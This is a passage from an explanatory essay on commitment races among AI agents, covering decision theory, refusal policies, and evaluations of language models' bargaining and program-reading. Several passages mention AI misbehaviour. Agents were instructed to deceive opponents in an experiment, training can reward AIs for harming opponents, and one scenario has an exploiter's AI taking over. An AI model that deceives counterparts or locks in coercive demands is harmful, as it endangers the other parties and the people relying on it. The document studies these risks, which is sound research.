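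Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but thought it was difficult to decide in advance which actions should depend on what they learn. If B lets its demand depend on A's, it encourages A to be rigid, but otherwise it risks a clash. B's better option depends on what it believes before it learns about A, and different agents may start with different beliefs. Two updateless agents that are each 90% sure the other will stay flexible would still both lock in 60 in the original game.

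Defenders of the reply often add that superintelligent agents would surely find a way around this. Soto thinks this inference works for problems whose difficulty stays fixed. Making a program more intelligent helps it beat a human at the board game Go, but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. More intelligent bargainers can find better ways to coordinate, but also cleverer ways to get a little more for themselves. Defenders need a further argument to show that the ability to coordinate improves faster.

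DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall. Fair demands are usually less risky than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them, and an agent would probably need rather extreme values and little to lose to prefer gambling on an aggressive demand. But he objects to treating the refusal policy as proof that such agents will not exist.

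### Commitments made without knowledge of the response

Suppose B meets an A that locked in a demand for 60 before it could know anything about B. B's refusals cannot have influenced this A, so B may wonder why it should refuse one time in six.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* at first argued that such rigid opponents would hardly matter. It compares a rigid agent to a rock with an ultimatum, arguing that a real rock is too stupid to have any power, and that if more intelligent beings made the rock after committing themselves, the negotiation is really with them. On 13 April 2025, its author was less certain than before but still gave the proposed solution a 75% chance of working. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, the possible exception for agents that commit in ignorance.

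With Yudkowsky's policy, this exception would raise B's expected payoff against such an A from 33 units to 40. But if A can guess that any sensible B would make the exception, A can deliberately avoid learning about B, lock in 60, and expect to get it. A would then benefit from guessing, even though the exception excludes agents that know about it.

A commenter replied that B's refusal punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even though only the rock is there to receive it. If many unfair agents turned themselves into rocks and hid their origins, others would come to suspect all rocks and refuse them, so the trick would stop working as more agents used it. The author conceded that this might be a better account of why commitment races end fairly. This account requires B's refusals to affect A's decision, even though A may be unable to predict B in detail. The author suggested that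 even a very complex mind may make decisions on simple principles, which a simpler mind can imagine and take into account.

Samin makes a similar distinction. Any driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that rolled down a hill by chance, because refusing to swerve would not reduce the number of falling boulders. But if someone pushed the boulder in the hope that drivers would swerve, Samin would treat it as a threat, even if that person had never thought about this particular driver.

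B therefore has to know why A is rigid. Suppose A builds a successor that likes conflict and values a clash at 55 units. Its demand for 60 then looks like one of Parfit's warnings, because it would rather fight than accept an even split, and no rate of refusal could make it settle for 50. But A may have built it precisely because refusal wouldn't make it settle. If A itself would get nothing from a clash, B could still have deterred A from building the successor by refusing its demand one time in six. To respond correctly, B has to find out whether A gave the successor its taste for conflict as a bargaining tactic, which A has a strong incentive to hide.

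### A policy without a general theory

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, doubts that anyone knows how to derive Yudkowsky's policy. Yudkowsky described what he would do in one game, and Dai does not know how to generalize that reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one. Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and says that he and others seem to have got stuck in roughly the same place.

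The ultimatum game specifies who makes the demand, what each side gets after a refusal, and a natural midpoint that looks fair, so a theory has to cover little else. In most real negotiations, an agent would have to decide what the parties are dividing, which division is fair, and whether the other side's conduct is a threat, a warning or a chance event. An agent that gets these judgements wrong will refuse fair demands or accept unfair ones, and the formula for the probability cannot correct these mistakes.

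Dai also thinks there may be no solution of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. Agents might instead try to win commitment races as cleverly as they can, or combine racing with trade and cooperation. He concludes that commitment races pose a fundamental challenge to decision theory, and warns against assuming that researchers already know roughly what an agent should do and only need to make AI do it.

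Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem and said he did not know how to resolve it. He had been describing properties he thought a solution must have, to rule out some naive proposals. His confidence rests partly on an analogy with the Prisoner's Dilemma. He developed an earlier decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents, each knowing how the other reasoned, could do no better than defect, and he recommends the same suspicion towards the idea that whoever commits first gets $9 out of $10. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because bargainers, unlike players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, also disagree about which alternative to aim for.

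Kokotajlo is optimistic even though he suspects that every simple decision procedure may do worse than many humans in a world of varied agents that learn about each other and can modify themselves. A better model might be a wise and virtuous person with excellent tools and plenty of time. He also imagines an agent that weighs consequences in the usual way but will not do anything it recognises as letting itself be exploited. Such an agent might avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents could commit to until it understood bargaining better.

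He is also hopeful because most agents will not start out as consequentialists unless someone builds them that way, and agents that understand commitment races have a reason to stop being consequentialists. Agents will probably also have acquired defences against exploitation through their history, as people have through evolution and culture. Human societies have also developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests cooperate without rewarding bullies, and history provides some evidence of how well each idea worked.

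DiGiovanni replied that a rule against being exploited is reliable only if would-be exploiters respond to it. Agents that fear losing bargaining power may adopt equally firm rules against settling for a fair share. Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in cannot be exploited, since exploitation means the exploiter benefits, but he accepted that others might still do terrible things to it. DiGiovanni said they basically agreed. An agent can easily make itself unexploitable, but it is hard to do so without losing too much to conflict.

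Dai questioned the evidence from human history, since people often give in to threats, including empty ones, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. Kokotajlo pointed out that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. This supports his view that a society can control threats even when most of its members would yield to them. But the kidnapping example relies on a government that is already stronger than the kidnappers, and agents in a commitment race may meet before any such authority exists. Kokotajlo expects most AGIs to build a cooperative society, but he is not confident enough to consider the problem solved, and he called it one of his top priorities.

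### Common knowledge or convergence

The refusal policy can prevent incompatible lock-in only if A, when choosing its own demand, already expects unfair demands to fail. A could know this because it has learned B's policy, or infer it because agents like B reason as A does.

Agents that rely on learning each other's policies can clash even when both policies are sensible, if each misjudges what the other will do. Suppose neither A nor B intends to ask for more than 50, but each wrongly expects the other to lock in 60. Neither can see the other's demand before choosing, so each applies its policy to the demand it expects, and one time in six it refuses that demand by locking in 60 itself. About 3% of the time both do this and clash, although both were willing to split the prize evenly.

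The agents lack common knowledge of their policies. To have it, each must know the other's policy, know that the other knows its own, and so on. They could come close by inspecting each other before either commits. But if both can count on doing that, they already meet premise 5 of the reply, which requires everything to be in place before the first irreversible commitment. If one agent can commit before the inspection, it may learn the other's policy only after committing, even if that policy is sound.

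Agents that have had no contact would have to rely on reasoning their way to the same choice, but they don't need to be certain that they reason alike. Suppose A thinks there is a probability r that B reasons enough like A to make the same choice, and that B will otherwise stay flexible. Locking in a demand for 60 then gives A 60 × (1 − r), because A gets nothing if B makes the same demand. Staying flexible gives A 50, so A does better by staying flexible if r is above about 17%. For a demand of 90, r has to be above about 44%. Once r reaches 50%, no demand does better than staying flexible.

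However, A has to treat its own choice as settling B's. If A considers only what its choice causes, it will conclude that holding back cannot change B's choice, because B has already chosen or will choose independently. The calculation also assumes that agents who reason alike will arrive at an even split. If their positions differ, they need a shared standard of fairness as well as a shared way of making decisions.

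DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that capable agents would converge this far. They may have to make important commitments before they are capable enough to find the best methods. Even agents that accept the same decision theory can describe a situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts when an ideal calculation would take too long. The best bargaining method also depends on whom an agent expects to meet.

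Two agents could therefore learn different policies from experience without either making a mistake. Suppose A has bargained mostly over small stakes with agents that give in, and has learned to demand 60. B has dealt mostly with agents that test its resolve, and has learned to refuse such demands a quarter of the time. If they then meet over something important, and A locks in its usual demand before learning how B differs from the agents A met earlier, there is a 25% chance that both get nothing.

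## Whether careful reasoning about commitment comes with general capability

Agents that would eventually settle on compatible policies must still do so before one of them takes an irreversible step. The reply assumes that any agent able to bind itself would see the danger (premise 1) and see it in time (premise 5). Whether that holds depends partly on whether agents become able to commit before they can reason well about commitment.

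### The case for leaving the problem to capable agents

A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda asked why the Center didn't assume that powerful AIs would solve these problems themselves. The commenter also asked how tests of current AI systems could show how powerful ones would bargain.

There is a good case for leaving the problem to capable agents. The danger of incompatible commitments is easy to describe, and Schelling illustrated it with just two letters crossing in the post. An AI that has learned from human writing has probably met the game of Chicken many times, and future systems can also read the proposals for avoiding clashes. An agent that can safely rewrite its own code must be good at predicting the effects of its changes. It would be odd if such an agent never considered that its counterpart might make the same change.

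The agent also has a selfish reason to get this right, because a clash would hurt it too. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that even an AI with the wrong goals has no clear incentive to sabotage research on safe Pareto improvements, since they make all parties better off. Capable AIs could probably do this research much faster than people can. Clifton and colleagues accept this point and conclude that researchers should give lower priority to questions they can leave to trustworthy AI assistants.

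DiGiovanni, who leads the Center's work on safe Pareto improvements, himself expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. But he thinks people can't leave as much to later AIs as the objection suggests. Ways of making cooperative commitments credible may take a long time to develop. And if early AIs or their developers lock in a bad decision, later AIs cannot undo it, even if they understand the mistake.

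### Which ability comes first

Binding an agent can take much less skill than judging whether to bind it. A program that refuses every offer below 60 needs a line or two of code, but deciding whether to use it requires a good estimate of what the other side has done and can verify.

People also have reasons to build systems that can commit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects such incentives because credible commitments help parties cooperate when they don't trust each other. It warns that the same ability could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and could prevent anyone from stepping in when the stakes are high.

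The need for credibility partly supports the reply. An early AI gains little from a commitment that others cannot verify, and reliable verification may require advanced methods. But an AI that overestimates how convincing it is might commit anyway.

Clifton gives three reasons AGIs might fail to use commitment and disclosure to avoid conflict. The first is that early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design successors, examine an opponent's inner workings or anticipate conflicts by reflecting on their own thinking. Until then, they might be little better than people at preventing conflict.

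Another reason is strategic pressure. Suppose A could spend a year designing a successor that B can fully inspect, after which they would split the prize evenly, 50 units each. If there is a chance x that B uses that year to get so far ahead that A ends up with nothing, A expects 50 × (1 − x) units from doing the work. In the earlier example with slow verification, each agent expected 45 units from racing, with a 10% chance of a clash. A therefore prefers to race if x is above 10%, even though it foresees the possible clash. Clifton considers such pressure most plausible early on, when several AGIs are developing at once.

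His third reason, computational limits, could apply at any level of ability. How willing a complex civilization of AGIs is to fight may depend on so many factors that others can find out only by running computationally demanding simulations. More capable agents can run bigger simulations, but they may also be harder to simulate.

Kokotajlo describes how an AI could enter a commitment race before it is wise enough to avoid one. Early on, it might come to choose actions purely by their consequences, because its designers built it that way or because it picked up the habit from its surroundings. This works fairly well for an agent acting alone. By the time the AI can redesign itself, it may already be thinking about commitment races and have a reason to join one.

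### Skills that may not carry over

DiGiovanni argues that an agent can be good at solving problems alone, and even at collective action problems, without being good at handling commitment races. Some habits that usually serve an agent well, such as gathering more information before acting, can fail there. An agent gets only one attempt at an irreversible demand, whereas in many other tasks it can fail and try again. DiGiovanni thinks it would be complacent to assume that early AGIs will definitely reason about these problems better than people who have specialized in them.

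The Center is also unsure whether ordinary progress in AI will bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. Its researchers have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. They add that models already help with some conceptual tasks and may soon help with many more.

Greater understanding can also make an agent more dangerous. Two agents that have never thought of binding themselves would split the prize. If they understand the game perfectly and can each lock in a demand for 90% of it, they clash 64% of the time in the mixed equilibrium.

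### What AI systems could inherit from people

Wei Dai thinks people handle threats badly, and that AIs which learn from people or defer to them would do about as badly. He expects many future threats to be unlike anything in human history, so human intuitions about them may become less reliable. He also thinks victims of these threats could fare much worse than exploited people do today. Exploiters who want people's labour have to keep them alive and stop them from rebelling. A future exploiter could instead make its victims build an AI that serves the exploiter, and let that AI take over.

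Kokotajlo agrees that people are bad at this, but notes that society still exists and mostly functions. If AGIs were only as competent as people, he would expect them to talk, squabble, perhaps fight sometimes, and eventually form a stable government. He adds that AGIs that learn from people could surpass them, depending on how they learn. But he accepts that AGIs that defer to people would perform at roughly a human level. He thinks this accounts for much of the risk of very nasty conflict, and that another part, possibly a larger one, comes from people building naive consequentialists.

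The human record is reassuring only if AGIs could recover from their failures as human societies have. If ten disputes each carry a 4% risk of a clash, the chance of at least one clash is about one in three. A society can survive a clash over something small, but a single clash could be fatal if everything is at stake.

Knowing the theory may not be enough either. Another participant in the discussion knew of several groups of people who ended up punishing each other because they followed slightly different principles. They were trying to be rational, and some had drawn on research into how ideal agents should behave. This is only an anecdote, but it resembles Kokotajlo's story of two AGIs with different definitions of bullying.

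Training could also make AIs more willing to fight. Clifton notes that if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, they reward agents for harming those opponents, even when doing so leaves the agents themselves somewhat worse off. Suppose A comes to care only about its lead over B (A's units minus B's). The table shows A's lead in the 100-unit example.

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
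|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 0 | −20 |
| A locks in 60 | +20 | 0 |

A now does better by locking in its demand, whatever B does, because it sees a clash as no worse than an even split. Better reasoning would only confirm this choice, even if the people who built A wanted it to get as many units as possible.

People can also make the commitment themselves. If a developer permanently commits an early AI to accepting no less than 60, the AI's understanding of the danger makes no difference. DiGiovanni gives this as one reason to study the problem now, so that researchers can recognize bad decisions about early AIs' commitments and advise against them.

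### Whether views about decision theory correct themselves

An agent's decision theory determines whether it treats its own choice as settling what similar agents will do. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice causes, while one that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way.

Two exact copies that know they are copies would both stay flexible under functional decision theory, but might clash under causal decision theory. A capable agent that follows causal decision theory could notice this and rewrite itself, but it would judge the rewrite by its effects. It would have a reason to become cooperative towards agents if making the change could cause them to see or predict it, but not towards a distant copy that already exists and will never learn of the change. It could therefore improve itself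 and still behave as before towards agents it has no contact with.

The Center, citing work by Cooper and others, says that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting in this way. If so, later AIs might inherit the attitudes of earlier AIs, or of the people who built them, even if nobody locks those attitudes in.

Some recent models agree about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 trials. Both companies have since released newer models. The result is some evidence that capable agents converge, but the two models may have learned the same answer from similar texts. A model can also endorse a theory without applying it when it bargains.

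The same work's main experiment suggests that training can change these views. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, to train the model Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against a twin. Afterwards it was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, based on 1,000 samples. We might expect this if the training rewarded each twin separately, because defecting earns more whatever the other twin does.

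The researchers describe a more systematic measure that uses 130 questions from DTBench, a test of decision-theoretic reasoning by Oesterheld and colleagues. The answers show whether a model agrees with causal decision theory, with its rival evidential decision theory, with both or with neither. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to treat its choice as evidence about what others will do. The researchers also want to measure the effect of training in more realistic settings and look for ways to counter it.

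### Tests of reasoning about commitments

The Center defends testing current models on the grounds that AI safety researchers commonly study them to prepare for more dangerous ones. Its planned tests would check whether models endorse commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, misunderstand these improvements or are overconfident about disputed questions. One test, especially relevant to premise 5, would check whether a model facing a high-stakes decision looks into such improvements before committing, when it has the time and tools.

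*Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to start testing models for behavior and reasoning incompatible with safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and what should count as an unambiguous failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk has posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will unwisely rule out these improvements, according to its *Summer Update 2026*, which gives no failure rates. The Center thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it does not know how well the results will carry over to future AIs.

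### Reading and writing programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict what a program will do, which is one of the skills that conditional commitments need. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, written as code. For each strategy, the model had to say whether that strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The table shows how often some of the models were right.

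| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning, with names in the code scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40% | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 85% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Kimi K2 | 80% | 87% | 83% |
| o4-mini | (reasons by default) | 88% | 84% |

The models did almost as well when the names in the code gave no clues, so they were not relying mainly on familiar names. They were less accurate with programs that act partly at random. Stronger models released since then, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, may do better.

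Even a fairly low error rate could do a lot of harm when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose B has locked in 60, and A plans to give way to locked-in demands and lock in 60 against everyone else. If A misreads B's program 12% of the time, they clash that often and A expects about 35 units, compared with the 40 it would get from this B by always staying flexible.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, in ten runs of ten meetings each. They told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. Before writing a new program, each agent could inspect its opponent's previous one. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to exploitation.

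The researchers then used the payoffs to simulate which types would spread through a population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable. In a coin-collecting game, simple payoff maximizers took over. All the agents used the same model, so these differences came from their instructions and the game, not from general capability.

The agents' programs read their opponents' code most often in the first meeting and much less often afterwards. Instead, the agents rewrote their programs in response to what opponents had done before, and about 90% of their later strategies showed this reaction. They could learn this way because they could replace their programs after every meeting, which an agent that has locked in a demand cannot do.

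### Bargaining and surrogate goals

Some experiments come closer to the 100-unit example. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a game in which two models simultaneously demand shares of 100 tokens and both get nothing if the demands total more than 100. It also includes two versions of Chicken, one with a larger penalty for crashing.

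As the title indicates, models from different providers and generations differ in how they cooperate. Such differences matter even if each model reasons well. If one company's models always demanded 60 tokens and another's always 50, they would get nothing whenever they met. But the models in these games choose their demands at the same time, so they never decide whether to commit early or wait, and the games test only part of the reply.

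*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports what its authors believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. They compared ways of making a model treat threats against a surrogate goal as it would otherwise treat ordinary threats, and checked whether these methods made the model more or less likely to give in to pointless threats. Because the researchers supplied the surrogate goals, the experiments test whether a model can use this safeguard, not whether it would think of adopting one before committing to a demand.

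### Mistakes and rational gambles

A model that commits early may still have reasoned well. The table lists four situations in which A might lock in a demand of 60.

| A's situation | A's best choice | What locking in would reflect |
|---|---|---|
| A has good evidence of a 25% chance that B will lock in, but overlooks it | Stay flexible | Lack of foresight |
| A believes the chance is 25%, but compares the payoffs incorrectly | Stay flexible | A mistake in reasoning |
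| A's evidence points to a 10% chance | Lock in | A rational gamble |
| A cares only about its lead over B | Lock in | A's goals |

Greater capability should help with the first two cases. In the third, A would need better evidence about B, which it may not be able to get before it has to choose. In the fourth, A would need different goals.

Suppose agents that often overlook the danger lock in a demand for 60 in 30% of their encounters, so they clash 9% of the time. Agents that reason perfectly but play the mixed equilibrium make the same commitment 20% of the time and clash 4% of the time. Perfect reasoning would then prevent just over half of the clashes.

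The Center's planned tests focus on clear mistakes for a similar reason. A model fails if it rejects a safe Pareto improvement because it is confused about other agents' incentives, but not if it has a legitimate reason for rejecting it. A model could therefore pass every test and still lock in 60 when it sees a 10% chance that its counterpart will do the same.
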